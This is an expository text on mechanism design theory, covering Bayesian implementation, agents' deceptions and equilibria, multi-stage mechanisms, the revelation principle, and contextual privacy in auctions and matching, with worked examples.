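A deception δ is a list of functions, one for each agent, where δi(θi) is the type that agent i reports when his true type is θi. If the agents follow δ and the planner applies f to their reports, she gets f(δ(θ)) instead of f(θ). In the example, δ sends both of Ann's types to A2 and both of Bob's to B2, so f(δ(θ)) is y at every profile. A deception is harmful if f(δ(θ)) differs from f(θ) at some profile that can occur. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to give the planner's outcome, so no harmful deception can be an equilibrium.

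### Letting Ann object

Palfrey shows how to remove the bad equilibrium by giving Ann something more to say. Along with her type, she must now say "truth" or "lie". If she says "lie", the planner treats Bob's report as the opposite of what he said:

| | Bob reports B1 | Bob reports B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports A1 and says "truth" | x | y |
| Ann reports A1 and says "lie" | y | x |
| Ann reports A2 and says "truth" | z | y |
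| Ann reports A2 and says "lie" | y | z |

If Bob always reports B2, Ann says "lie" and gets her favourite outcome, x or z, instead of y. But Bob of type B2 would then rather report B1 and get y than risk z, which eliminates the bad equilibrium. Honesty remains an equilibrium because, when Bob tells the truth, Ann's average payoff is the same whichever word she uses, so she has no reason to say "lie". In another equilibrium, Ann always says "lie" and Bob always reports the opposite of his type, but this also produces f.

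This works only if the agents don't randomise. Suppose Bob is honest, A1 always says "truth", and A2, who is indifferent between the two words, says "lie" one time in three. Bob still does best by being honest, since B1 averages 1.17 from the truth and 0.83 from a lie, and B2 averages −0.5 from the truth and −1.5 from a lie. When Ann is A2, the planner then gets the wrong outcome a third of the time.

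### Bayesian monotonicity

When A2 says "lie", she is asking to replace f with a rule that picks y if Bob reports B1 and z if he reports B2. She prefers this rule to f when Bob always reports B2, but not when he is honest. In 1986 Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler showed that full implementation always needs an objection of this kind.

The condition is called Bayesian monotonicity. Write E[· | θi] for an average over the other agents' types using the beliefs of type θi, and let w be a rule that depends only on the others' reports. For every harmful deception δ, there must be an agent i and a rule w such that

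E[ui(f(θ′i, θ−i), θ) | θ′i] ≥ E[ui(w(θ−i), θ) | θ′i] for every type θ′i of agent i,

E[ui(w(δ−i(θ−i)), θ) | θi] > E[ui(f(δ(θ)), θ) | θi] for at least one type θi,

where θ in the payoffs is always the true profile. If everyone is honest, no type of agent i prefers w to f. If everyone follows δ, some type does.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a mechanism with outcome function g fully implements f, and let s be an equilibrium that produces f. Take a harmful deception δ and let each agent of type θi make the move si(δi(θi)), as if he were the type he pretends to be. The outcome is f(δ(θ)), which is wrong somewhere, so these strategies can't form an equilibrium. Some type θi of some agent i must therefore gain by making another move m. Define

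w(θ−i) = g(m, s−i(θ−i)).

Type θi therefore prefers w to f under the deception, which gives the strict inequality. Because s is an equilibrium, no type of agent i gains by deviating to m when the others play s−i, which gives the other inequality.

Yan (2024), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, points out that only deceptions that are equilibria of the direct mechanism cause a problem. If a deception δ is not an equilibrium, some type of some agent i gains by reporting a different type, θ″i, than the one δ prescribes. The rule "apply f as if agent i had reported θ″i" can then serve as w, because incentive compatibility implies that no type of agent i prefers this rule to f when the other agents report truthfully.

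Some attractive rules fail Bayesian monotonicity. In Palfrey's example with private values, three voters choose between a and b by majority, and each independently prefers b with probability r. Honest voting is a dominant strategy. But if r² is above 1/2, every mechanism that has majority rule as an equilibrium outcome also has an equilibrium in which b always wins. To rule out that equilibrium, the planner needs someone to object when everyone votes for b regardless of preference. Only a voter who prefers a would object, and the alternative rule w he proposes would have to choose a when the other two both vote for b. With honest voters, w would therefore give him a more than half the time, while majority rule gives him a with probability 1 − r², which is less than half. He would ask for w even if everyone were honest, so the planner can't accept the objection. If the planner may use lotteries,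 w can choose a with only a small probability when the other two both vote for b, and the objection becomes acceptable.

Whether anyone can object also depends on what the agents know about each other. In Yan's example, a board relies on a senior and a junior analyst, each of whom privately sees a high or a low signal of demand. Both signals are high with probability 1/3, both are low with probability 1/3, and each mixed case has probability 1/6. The board wants to invest if both signals are high, leave the market if the senior analyst's signal is low, and otherwise carry on as before. The analysts care only about money, and the board pays them when their reports agree. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium for both analysts to always report high, always report low, or always report the opposite of what they saw.

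A compliance officer who likes the status quo can object when the analysts always report high or always report low, but nobody can object when they always report the opposite of their signals. The chief executive prefers investing to carrying on and carrying on to leaving, but she can't object because she considers any pair of signals as likely as the pair with both signals flipped. Suppose she gets a hint about the junior analyst's signal that is right slightly more than half the time. If the hint is "high", she thinks two high signals are more likely than two low ones, and she can propose swapping the board's decisions for those two cases. The swap would hurt her if the analysts were honest but helps her if they reverse their reports. If the hint is "low", she can propose the same kind of swap for the two mixed cases. Yan also proves that extra information about others can only make incentive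 compatibility harder to satisfy, so he gives it only to agents for whom honesty is a dominant strategy.

### Three or more agents and the integer game

With at least three agents, incentive compatibility and Bayesian monotonicity are often sufficient as well as necessary for full implementation. Palfrey gives a version for agents who divide a fixed stock of goods. Each agent reports a type and writes down 0, a positive integer, or a rule w that doesn't depend on his own report. The planner then proceeds as follows.

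- If everyone writes 0, she applies f to the reported types.
- If exactly one agent writes something else, she still applies f, unless he has proposed a rule w that none of his types would prefer to f with honest agents. In that case she applies w.
- If two or more agents write something other than 0, she gives all the goods to the one with the highest integer.

It is an equilibrium for every agent to report honestly and write 0. An agent who deviates alone can get only the outcome of a false report or of a rule w, and he prefers neither to the outcome of reporting honestly.

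In any other equilibrium, everyone must also write 0. If one agent wrote something else, each of the others could take all the goods by writing a large enough integer. There are at least two others, and they can't both have all the goods already, so one of them would do it. With only two agents this step fails, because the one other agent might already have everything. So everyone writes 0 and the agents follow some deception δ. If δ is harmful, Bayesian monotonicity guarantees that some agent gains by proposing a rule w.

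In *Bayesian Implementation*, Jackson (1991) proved the general theorem for economic environments, where at least two agents would want to change any given outcome at any profile. The theorem does not cover Ann and Bob, because there are only two of them and because they both like x best at (A1, B1). For other environments, Jackson gives a stronger sufficient condition that combines Bayesian monotonicity with a limit on any one agent's power to veto an outcome that all the others like best.

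The main objection is to the contest over integers, in which nobody has a best reply because there is always a larger integer. The proof removes bad equilibria by sending agents who misbehave into a game with no equilibrium, where equilibrium theory doesn't predict what people would do. A planner can use a contest with finitely many numbers, but Palfrey notes that this typically adds unwanted equilibria in which agents randomise. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen also found a rule that only mechanisms with infinitely many messages can implement, although there are finitely many types and outcomes. Palfrey sees the general mechanisms as impractical, but useful for proving that implementation is possible. He hopes planners can find simpler ones for particular problems, as with Ann's extra word.

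### Profiles that cannot occur

So far every combination of types has been possible. Suppose instead that only (A1, B1) and (A2, B2) can occur, so each agent knows the other's type. Suppose also that the planner would accept either of two rules, "always x" or "always y", and that her mechanism has an equilibrium for each. Then Ann and Bob can play the x equilibrium's moves at (A1, B1) and the y equilibrium's moves at (A2, B2). This is also an equilibrium, because each agent knows which profile has occurred. The planner gets x at one profile and y at the other, so she can't fully implement her pair of rules unless she also accepts this mixture.

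Jackson's closure condition requires the planner to accept such mixtures whenever the possible profiles divide into groups and it is always common knowledge which group the true profile is in. She must then accept any rule that follows one acceptable rule on one group and another on the rest. Closure has no effect if all four of Ann and Bob's profiles are possible, because no such division exists, or if she accepts only one rule.

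Agents can sometimes combine two equilibria even when the states can't be divided into groups such that everyone always knows which group the true state is in. Saglam (2007), in *A Unified Theory of Implementation*, adapts an example of Jackson's with four agents and three states. Agents 1 and 2 can't tell state 1 from state 2, and agents 3 and 4 can't tell state 2 from state 3. The planner would accept either *a* in every state or *b* in every state. In states 1 and 3, agents 1 and 2 prefer *a* while agents 3 and 4 prefer *b*, and in state 2 nobody cares. If each agent plays the *a* equilibrium whenever he thinks state 1 is possible and the *b* equilibrium otherwise, everyone plays the *a* equilibrium in state 1 and the *b* equilibrium in state 3. Their strategies differ in state 2, but nobody cares about the outcome there, so no agent gains by deviating. The result is an equilibrium that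 gives *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 3, which the planner doesn't want.

Everyone plays the b equilibrium in state 3. In state 2 the moves clash, but nobody has a reason to change because nobody cares about the outcome there. The planner gets a in state 1 and b in state 3, a combination she did not want. Her pair of rules satisfies incentive compatibility, closure and Bayesian monotonicity, so these conditions aren't sufficient for implementation outside economic environments.

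Impossible profiles can also help the planner, because a joint report that couldn't be true proves that somebody lied. In Dutta and Vohra's economy, exactly one of three consumers is of type a. If the a consumer claims to be b, the planner receives no reports of a, and if a b consumer claims to be a, she receives two. She can therefore always detect a single lie, although she may not know who told it. If she can destroy all the goods whenever the reports are impossible, no consumer gains by lying alone.

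This is a case of non-exclusive information, in which the other agents together can always work out any one agent's type. When at least three agents have non-exclusive information, the planner can check each report against the rest, so incentive compatibility is no longer an obstacle. Complete information, where everyone knows every agent's type, is the extreme case. Palfrey and Srivastava assume the opposite, that the others can't rule out any of an agent's types even by pooling what they know. This is also true of Ann and Bob.

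But the threat to destroy the goods can sustain a coordinated lie as well as the truth. Suppose consumer 1 always reports a and the other two always report b. The planner hears exactly one a, so she never detects a lie. If consumer 2 is the real a and admits it, the planner hears two a's and destroys everything. Non-exclusive information lets the planner make honesty an equilibrium, but to rule out equilibria like this one, she still needs someone who will object to a joint lie.

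### Weaker requirements

A planner can implement more rules if agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A voter who prefers a has no good reason to vote for b in a majority vote, since his vote either makes no difference or gives him the outcome he likes less. Palfrey and Srivastava prove that if agents avoid such strategies, a planner can make any incentive-compatible rule the unique equilibrium outcome. They assume that values are private, that there are at least three agents, and that no type is indifferent among all outcomes. The result doesn't extend to interdependent values. In Palfrey's vote with interdependent values, every mechanism that produces the right outcomes also has an equilibrium in which no agent uses a weakly dominated strategy and the outcome is always b.

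A planner can instead accept a small chance of the wrong outcome. In virtual implementation, she fully implements a rule that gives f(θ) with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, prove that this is possible if and only if f is incentive compatible and satisfies virtual monotonicity, provided that no type is ever indifferent among all outcomes. Virtual monotonicity still requires someone to object to each harmful deception, but he can compare w with any incentive-compatible rule instead of f. The planner can run that other rule with a small probability, which makes objecting to the deception worthwhile.

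This is a much weaker condition. It holds if any two types of the same agent have different average preferences over the outcomes, including how strongly they prefer one to another. With three or more outcomes, almost all environments satisfy this. Ann and Bob's example does, since B1 and B2 rank the outcomes in the same order but dislike z to different degrees, and the theorem covers two agents. Even the vote with interdependent values satisfies virtual monotonicity. Duggan's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Implementation* (1995), which has the same title as Jackson's paper, had already found conditions under which incentive compatibility alone is enough. But Serrano and Vohra's theorem covers only equilibria without randomisation, and the planner must be willing to carry out the wrong outcome when the lottery selects it.

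### Questioning in stages

When a planner questions agents in stages, the same report leaves a different consistent set Θ(h) depending on the agents' strategies, and the planner can exploit this. Suppose Bob has reported B2. If he is honest, only B2 remains possible, but if he always reports B2, both of his types do. The planner could now offer him a choice between y and a lottery that gives x with probability 0.7 and z with probability 0.3. B2 values the lottery at −1 and takes y, while B1 values it at 1.4 and takes the lottery, which reveals his type.

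On its own, the offer would only reward B1 for lying, so the planner has to use the answer differently. Bergin and Sen's *Extensive Form Implementation in Incomplete Information Environments* shows how to do this with three agents. One of its examples is the majority vote that no one-stage mechanism could fully implement. All three voters report their types, and the first voter may also issue a challenge. If he does and all three reports agree, the second voter picks the outcome. Otherwise the majority wins.

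If everyone is honest, three reports of b mean that the second voter prefers b, so he picks it and the first voter's challenge changes nothing. If everyone always reports b, the second voter may in fact prefer a, so a first voter who prefers a gains by challenging. But if he challenges, a third voter who prefers b gains by reporting a, because the reports then disagree and b wins by two to one. Always reporting b is therefore not an equilibrium, with or without the challenge. Bergin and Sen show that every equilibrium gives majority rule.

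The general condition is posterior reversal. For each harmful deception there must be a joint report, a challenger, a responder and two outcomes c and d with the following properties:

- After an honest joint report, every type the responder could still be likes c at least as much as d.
- After the same report under the deception, some type the responder could be strictly prefers d.
- No type of the challenger gains from having c in place of f's outcome when everyone is honest.
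- Some type of the challenger would like a different outcome from the one the deception gives him.

A planner can fully implement an incentive-compatible rule with a multi-stage mechanism if there are at least three agents, the environment is economic, and posterior reversal holds for every deception that violates Bayesian monotonicity. In Bergin and Sen's mechanism, a responder who picks d lets the challenger choose the outcome.

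The responder doesn't need private information. In another of their examples, agent 3 knows whether the state is a or b, and the planner wants the outcome to match it. Agent 3 likes outcomes a and b equally and dislikes two others, d and e. He reports the state, and agent 1 can challenge the report, in which case agent 2, the responder, chooses between d and e. She prefers d in state a, e in state b, and e if she has to rely on the prior. After an honest report of a, she knows the state and would pick d, which agent 1 likes less than a, so he doesn't challenge. If agent 3 reports a in both states, she learns nothing from his report and would pick e, which agent 1 on average likes better than a. Agent 1 therefore challenges, and since agent 3 dislikes e, he does better to report b when the state is b.

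In the honest equilibrium nobody challenges, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine what agent 2 should believe after a challenge. Bergin and Sen use sequential equilibrium, which treats an unexpected move as the limit of rare mistakes, so an unexpected challenge by agent 1 doesn't change what agent 3's report reveals. They also show that after some joint report, no belief is consistent with both honesty and the deception, because under the deception somebody is using a report that belongs to another type. The planner still has to find a choice that depends on this difference in beliefs.

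Penta (2009), in *Robust Dynamic Mechanism Design*, studies a planner who doesn't know agents' beliefs and makes a decision in each of several periods as they learn more. As in the one-period case, the planner can implement a rule under all beliefs if and only if it is ex post incentive compatible, and full implementation is possible if agents also don't care too much about each other's information. In Penta's example, the planner sets the size of a public good for two agents in each of two periods. Each agent puts weight 1 on his own information and γ on the other's, and his first-period signal still affects how much he values the good in the second period.

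An agent who misreported in the first period does best to misreport again in the second, to cancel the effect of the first misreport. Penta calls a strategy self-correcting if it starts out honest and corrects any earlier lie. He works backwards. For each possible pair of first-period reports, he eliminates the second-period reports that no agent would make. As in the auction with two bidders, the errors shrink to zero if γ is below 1, and only the self-correcting reports survive. The same argument then leaves only honest reports in the first period, so every equilibrium under every belief is honest. In general, the limit on how much agents may care about each other's information is tighter when earlier signals have a stronger effect on later decisions. Penta puts no restriction on what an agent believes immediately after someone deviates, so the result doesn't depend on how unexpected moves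 are treated.

### The planner's optimism

When a planner uses the revelation principle to replace a mechanism with a direct one, she may introduce bad equilibria, because the direct mechanism can lack messages that ruled them out in the original. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in every environment only if the planner assumes that the agents will play her favourite equilibrium.

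He lets the planner judge a mechanism by the set of payoffs that its equilibria could give her. She may attach any value to the set, as long as the value lies between the worst payoff and the best and varies continuously with the set. Suppose two agents each have type 0 or 1 with equal odds, independently, and the outcome records their reports. Each agent gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The planner gets 4 if both are honest, 2 if both lie and 1 if only one lies. In one equilibrium both are always honest, and in another both always lie. In every other equilibrium each agent tells the truth half the time on average, so the planner's expected payoff is 4/4 + 2/4 + 1/2 = 2. The planner's equilibrium payoffs are therefore 4 and 2.

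Whitmeyer then gives each agent a third message, C, with payoffs chosen so that C is always better for an agent than lying and, once nobody lies, the truth is better than C. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and the planner gets 4 for certain. No direct mechanism can match this. To get 4 at every profile, the outcome must record the true types, and each agent has only two reports for his two types, which leaves none to serve as C. Unless the planner is optimistic enough to value the pair {4, 2} at 4, she strictly prefers the mechanism with C, and the revelation principle fails for her. Whitmeyer extends the argument to any set of payoffs. He also shows that without this optimism the principle fails even if the environments all have private values and independent types.

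The requirements are stricter if the agents know the prior and the planner knows only that it belongs to some set. The principle then holds in every environment only if all the priors in the set give each type the same beliefs about the others. If at least two agents have two or more types each, this means that she must know the prior. Even when this condition holds, she must assume the best case about any remaining uncertainty over the prior, which can arise, for example, when only one agent has more than one type. Otherwise she may do better by letting an agent who knows the prior choose the outcome, since a direct mechanism that asks only for types gives him no way to report it. If his type includes his knowledge of the prior, the principle again requires only optimism about equilibria.

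When the planner can use transfers, it hardly needs to assume that agents will play the equilibrium it prefers. Whitmeyer assumes private values, independent types, and agents who value an extra dollar equally at every level of wealth. He shows that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with a single equilibrium, in which agents report their types truthfully and the planner gets almost the same payoff.

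The method works for f, although a planner with transfers could choose a better rule. Suppose Bob pays Ann one unit if the numbers of their reported types match, and Ann pays Bob one unit if they don't. The planner also pays Bob 0.01 for reporting B1. If the other agent is honest, the payments between Ann and Bob average zero whatever an agent reports. Honesty is therefore still an equilibrium, and the 0.01 removes B1's indifference.

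No other equilibrium exists, even if the agents randomise:

- If Bob reported B2 more than half the time, A2 would always report A2, so Ann would report A2 at least half the time. B1 would then strictly prefer to report B1, and Bob could not be reporting B2 more than half the time.
- If Bob reported B1 more than half the time, A1 would always report A1, so Ann would report A1 at least half the time. B2 would then strictly prefer to report B2, which is again a contradiction.
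- So Bob reports each type exactly half the time. Ann's best reply is to be honest, and Bob's best reply to an honest Ann is to be honest too.

The planner spends 0.005 on average. In the general construction, she pairs different agents' reports in a similar way and raises the stakes until only the honest equilibrium remains.

The payments between the agents average zero only if the planner has the right probabilities for their types. Suppose Ann is in fact A1 with probability 0.6. Under f alone, B1 would average 1.2 by telling the truth and 1 by lying. With the payments, he averages 1.01 by telling the truth and 1.2 by lying, so he lies.

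## What the planner knows after each question

In a direct mechanism the planner learns every agent's type, which is often more than she needs. Under f the outcome is y whenever Bob is B2, so she doesn't need Ann's type in that case, but she learns it anyway. This extra knowledge can expose her to criticism. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2024) describes a second-price auction of radio spectrum in New Zealand that exposed the government to criticism by revealing how much the highest bidder would have been willing to pay. A planner who asks one question at a time can stop as soon as she knows enough to choose the outcome.

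### The tree of questions

A mechanism played in stages forms a tree. Each node is a history h with its consistent set Θ(h), and each branch leaving it is an answer the agent questioned at h might give. Golowich and Li (2022), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, define such a tree by assigning each node one set of types per agent. At the root, each set contains all of that agent's types. A question to agent i divides his set into parts, one for each answer, and leaves the other agents' sets unchanged.

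So Θ(h) stays a product, as it did in Ann and Bob's open ballot, when every combination of types is possible. If Θ(h) = T1 × ... × Tn and agent i answers m, then

Θ(h, m) = {θi ∈ Ti : agent i's strategy prescribes m at h} × T−i.

If some profiles can't occur, Θ(h) contains the possible profiles within such a product.

The product structure limits what the planner can find out. If (θ1, θ2) and (θ′1, θ′2) are both consistent with the answers she has received, then so are (θ1, θ′2) and (θ′1, θ2).

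The planner can stop at h if f gives the same outcome at every profile in Θ(h). Otherwise, any outcome she chose would be wrong for at least one profile that might be the true one, so she has to keep asking.

For Ann and Bob, suppose both are truthful and the planner asks Bob first:

- Ask Bob. All four profiles are possible.
  - If he is B2, (A1, B2) and (A2, B2) remain. Stop and choose y.
  - If he is B1, (A1, B1) and (A2, B1) remain. Ask Ann.
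    - If she is A1, stop and choose x.
    - If she is A2, stop and choose z.

If the planner asks Ann first, the tree is larger:

- Ask Ann. All four profiles are possible.
  - If she is A1, the outcome could be x or y. Ask Bob.
    - If he is B1, stop and choose x.
    - If he is B2, stop and choose y.
  - If she is A2, the outcome could be z or y. Ask Bob.
    - If he is B1, stop and choose z.
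    - If he is B2, stop and choose y.

Asking Bob first takes 1.5 questions on average instead of 2, and the planner never finds out Ann's type when Bob is B2. Asking Ann first always reveals both types, just as sealed reports would. (The order can also affect incentives, if Bob hears Ann's answer before he gives his own.)

Which agent the planner should ask first depends on the rule. With transfers, she could choose x at (A1, B2) and have Ann pay Bob one unit whenever the outcome is z. Under that rule, learning that Ann is A1 is enough to determine the outcome, but learning that Bob is B2 is not, so the planner should ask Ann first and ask Bob only if Ann is A2.

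### Contextual privacy

Haupt and Hitzig call a set of questions, together with the agents' strategies for answering them, a protocol. A protocol violates agent i's contextual privacy at the profile (θi, θ−i) if he has another type θ′i such that

f(θi, θ−i) = f(θ′i, θ−i),

and yet the planner ends up able to tell the two profiles apart. She has then learned something about agent i that, given the others' types, did not affect the outcome. A rule is contextually private if some protocol carries it out without violating anybody's privacy at any profile.

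The rule f is contextually private because asking Bob first causes no violation. Asking Ann first violates her privacy at (A1, B2) and at (A2, B2), where the planner learns which type she has although the outcome is y for both.

European data protection law contains a similar principle, that organisations should limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. Differential privacy, an influential standard in computer science, is almost the opposite. In mechanism design, it requires that any one agent's report have a negligible effect on the outcome, whereas contextual privacy lets the planner learn only what affects the outcome.

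The definition records whose privacy a protocol violates and at which profiles, but not how badly. In their *Supplemental Appendix*, Haupt and Hitzig consider a single agent with types 1 to k and a rule that depends only on whether his type is k. Asking only whether it is k causes no violation. Asking whether it is 1, and then whether it is k, violates his privacy at every type below k. Making him reveal his exact type violates his privacy at the same types, so contextual privacy ranks these last two protocols equally, although full revelation is much more intrusive. To separate them, a planner can compare the final consistent sets and prefer the protocol that leaves larger ones.

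### A block that no order of questions can handle

For some rules every order of questions violates somebody's privacy. Take two agents, i with types a and a′ and j with types b and b′, and hold everyone else's type fixed. Suppose f gives outcome o in three of the four cells and a different outcome o′ in the fourth:

| | Agent j is b | Agent j is b′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent i is a | o | o |
| Agent i is a′ | o | o′ |

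The planner can't stop while all four profiles remain possible, so at some point she must ask a question that splits the block. All four profiles remain possible until the first such question. She asks it of one agent, who must be i or j because the other agents have the same types in all four profiles. If she asks i, the answer separates a from a′, and hence (a, b) from (a′, b), which share the outcome o. If she asks j, the answer separates (a, b) from (a, b′), which also share the outcome o. Either way, she violates the privacy of the agent she asks.

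A violation always occurs at (a, b), the cell diagonally opposite o′. Neither agent alone could change the outcome there by having a different type, but the two together could. Haupt and Hitzig prove that if a group of any size is collectively pivotal at a profile and none of its members is individually pivotal, every protocol that questions one agent at a time violates some member's privacy there. Cryptographers had already proved a version for blocks of four, which they call the corners lemma, in work that began with Benny Chor and Eyal Kushilevitz in 1989.

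The rule f avoids the problem because only two of its four cells share an outcome.

Haupt and Hitzig's example has two agents and two objects, which could be a north room and a south room. Each agent's type is the room he prefers. If they prefer different rooms, an efficient rule must give each agent the one he prefers. If they prefer the same room, either assignment is efficient, so there are four efficient rules. In the table, "N–S" means that agent 1 gets the north room and agent 2 the south room, and "S–N" means the reverse.

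| Agent 1 wants, agent 2 wants | Agent 1 has first claim on north, agent 2 on south | Agent 1 has first claim on south, agent 2 on north | Agent 1 chooses | Agent 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north, north | N–S | S–N | N–S | S–N |
| north, south | N–S | N–S | N–S | N–S |
| south, north | S–N | S–N | S–N | S–N |
| south, south | N–S | S–N | S–N | N–S |

Each of the two rules that divide the claims gives the same outcome in three cells and a different one in the fourth, so neither is contextually private. Under the rule that gives agent 1 first claim on north, a planner who asks agent 1 first can stop with N–S if he wants north, but has to ask agent 2 if he wants south. When agent 2 wants south, the outcome is N–S whatever agent 1 wants, so agent 1's answer is unnecessary at (north, south) and (south, south). If the planner asks agent 2 first, his answer is unnecessary at (north, north)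 and (north, south). The violation falls on the agent asked first, and at (north, south) there is one in either order.

Letting one agent choose does not violate contextual privacy, because the planner asks only him and his answer always decides the outcome. With two agents and two objects, a planner who wants both efficiency and contextual privacy must let one agent choose.

### Rules that pass and rules that fail

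The rule that lets agent 1 choose is a small serial dictatorship, in which agents pick one at a time, in a fixed order, from the remaining objects. All serial dictatorships are contextually private, because the planner asks each agent only for his favourite remaining object, and a different answer would give him a different object.

The first-price rule, under which the highest bidder wins and pays his bid, is also contextually private. The seller runs a descending auction. She starts at a high price, asks the bidders in turn whether they will buy, and lowers the price if nobody will. Suppose a bidder's answer at price p separates two of his types. The type that accepts gets the object at p, while the type that declines gets it at a lower price or not at all. The two types always lead to different outcomes, so the seller learns nothing that doesn't affect the outcome. She could also carry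 out the rule with sealed bids, but she would then see every losing bid.

The second-price rule fails when there are at least three bidders. Suppose one bidder's value is 9, and each of two others has a value of 4 or 6. The price is 6 if either of those two values is 6, and 4 only if both are 4. Three of the four possible combinations give the same price and the fourth gives a different one, so there is a violation when both values are 6. Either value alone would then be enough to set the price, but the seller can't learn the price without asking one of the two bidders a question that turns out to be unnecessary.

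Ruling out ties doesn't help if there are enough possible values. In an example of Haupt and Hitzig's, bidder 1's value is 0, 2 or 5, bidder 2's is 3, 7 or 8, and bidder 3's is 1, 4 or 6. The seller must ask somebody something, and whichever bidder she asks first, her question may separate two values that lead to the same outcome:

- If the other two have values 7 and 6, bidder 2 wins at a price of 6 whatever bidder 1's value is.
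- If the other two have values 0 and 1, bidder 2 wins at a price of 1 whatever his own value is.
- Any question that divides bidder 3's values separates 4 from 6 or 1 from 4. If the others have 0 and 3, he wins at a price of 3 with either 4 or 6. If the others have 5 and 7, bidder 2 wins at a price of 5 whether bidder 3 has 1 or 4.

This example leads to an exact test. Within a product set of profiles, two types of the same agent are linked if, for some types of the others, both give the same outcome. A rule fails if and only if there is a product set on which f is not constant and each agent's types are all connected by chains of links. The first question that splits such a set must separate two linked types, which is a violation. If there is no such set, then whenever the planner can't yet stop, some agent's remaining types fall into at least two groups with no links between them. She can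 ask him whether his type is in one of these groups, because types in different groups never lead to the same outcome when the others' types are held fixed. She can repeat this until f is constant.

Stable matching fails because of a block of four. Suppose students apply to schools, and a matching is stable if no student prefers a school that admitted someone with a lower score there. Schools a and b have one place each, and each of two students has two possible types:

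| | Prefers | Score at a | Score at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1, first type | a | 90 | 60 |
| Student 1, second type | b | 70 | 80 |
| Student 2, first type | b | 60 | 90 |
| Student 2, second type | a | 80 | 70 |

If both are of their first type, student 1 goes to a and student 2 to b. If only student 1 is of the second type, both want b, and student 2 gets it with 90 against 80. If only student 2 is of the second type, both want a, and student 1 gets it. They swap schools only when both are of their second type.

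The same kind of obstacle arises wherever changing the outcome takes two people. Haupt and Hitzig show that an efficient rule for exchanging houses fails if it lets owners refuse to trade. A violation occurs whenever two owners each prefer their own house to the other's, because a swap would require both preferences to change. Efficient markets with many buyers and sellers and a single price fail when two traders jointly determine that price. Majority voting among three people also fails, because if all three vote for a, no single voter could change the result but any two could.

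Under a stricter standard, the planner may learn something about an agent only if it changes that agent's own outcome. Haupt and Hitzig prove that the first-price rule is the only efficient auction rule that meets this standard and never leaves a bidder worse off than if he had not taken part.

### Whom to question last

When no protocol for a rule avoids privacy violations, the planner can still choose whose privacy to violate. Haupt and Hitzig call a protocol maximally contextually private if no other protocol for the same rule avoids some of its violations without adding new ones. They look for such protocols for the second-price rule.

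Suppose four bidders have values 4, 3, 8 and 2, so that bidder 3 wins and pays 4. The seller learns different things in different auctions:

| | Bidder 1 (value 4) | Bidder 2 (value 3) | Bidder 3 (value 8) | Bidder 4 (value 2) | Whose privacy she violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Ascending | 4 | 3 | above 4 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Ascending-join | 4 | 3 | above 4 | at most 4 | 2 |
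| Overdescending-join | 4 | at most 4 | 8 | at most 4 | 3 |

In an ascending auction, the price rises and bidders drop out when it reaches their values. The ascending-join auction starts with only two bidders, here 1 and 2, and adds another at the current price whenever someone drops out. Bidder 2 drops out at 3, and bidder 3 joins. Bidder 1 drops out at 4, and bidder 4 joins and leaves at once. The seller learns only that bidder 4's value is no more than 4, because she first questioned him at that price.

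In an overdescending auction, the price starts high, falls past the point where the first bidder accepts, and stops when a second one does. The seller learns the winner's exact value, but learns only that the losers' values are no higher than the final price. The "join" version delays some of the questions, which also protects the privacy of winners whom the seller asks late enough.

Both join auctions are maximally contextually private, so a seller must choose between protecting the winner and protecting the losers. A government selling spectrum may care more about the winner. Haupt and Hitzig suggest that a company that auctions advertising to the same customers every day may need to protect the losers.

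In each case the planner protects agents by questioning them later, because she needs to ask an agent less when she knows more about the others. For a large class of rules, including these auctions, Haupt and Hitzig prove that she can match any protocol's violations by asking only whether an agent's type is above some threshold and moving each agent's thresholds in one direction. She then only has to choose the order of questions and each agent's starting threshold.

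For some values, a good guess can protect more privacy than the ascending-join auction. If the seller suspects that bidder 1 will set the price at 4, she can ask everyone whether their value is above 4, and then ask bidder 1 whether his is exactly 4. With values 4, 3, 8 and 2, this violates nobody's privacy. But since the ascending-join auction is maximally contextually private, the guessing method must violate someone's privacy at some other profile of values where the ascending-join auction violates nobody's.

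If the planner waits to ask a question until she knows she needs the answer, the person she asks can infer something about the earlier answers. Gao and Tang (2025) show in *Private From Whom?* that, for most rules, a planner who questions agents one at a time can learn less only if the agents learn more about one another. With sealed first-price bids, the seller learns every value and each loser learns only that he lost. In a descending auction the seller learns less, but every loser can tell from the last price how much the winner was willing to pay. Under the second-price rule, however, an ascending auction gives bidders more privacy than sealed bids do, both from the seller and from one another. The ascending-join auction reveals even less to the seller than the ascending auction, but it doesn't give bidders more privacy from one another.

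### Counting answers

The corners argument depends on each question going to one agent. Suppose the two agents in the rooms example write their answers on unmarked slips, and somebody tells the planner only whether both want the room that the other has first claim on. She chooses S–N if they do and N–S if they don't. After a "no", three of the four profiles remain possible. They don't form a product set, so questions to one agent at a time could never have narrowed the possibilities to exactly these three.

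The planner loses this advantage if she hears the exact number. If she asks how many of them want the other's room, answers of 0 and 1 both lead to N–S, so she doesn't need to tell them apart. An exact count changes whenever a single agent changes his answer, so the first count that splits a block of four must separate two neighbouring cells with the same outcome. Haupt and Hitzig conclude that exact counts, like individual questions, fail whenever a group is collectively but not individually pivotal. When the count is 1, the planner doesn't know who wants to move, but under their definition the protocol still violates an agent's privacy if a different answer from him would have changed the count but not the outcome.

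When the answers are yes or no, the second-price rule passes as long as the two highest values differ. The seller raises the price and asks each time whether at least two bidders value the object above it. With values 4, 3, 8 and 2, the answer is yes at 3 and no at 4, so the price is 4. She then asks each bidder whether his value is above 4, and only bidder 3 says yes. Every answer mattered, because the price would have been higher if anybody else had said yes, but she never learns which bidder set the price.

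If the two highest values are equal, this last round causes a violation. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 both have a value of 8, and bidder 1 wins ties. Bidder 1 would win and pay 8 whether his value was 8 or 9, but the planner can distinguish the two from his answer to whether his value is above 8.

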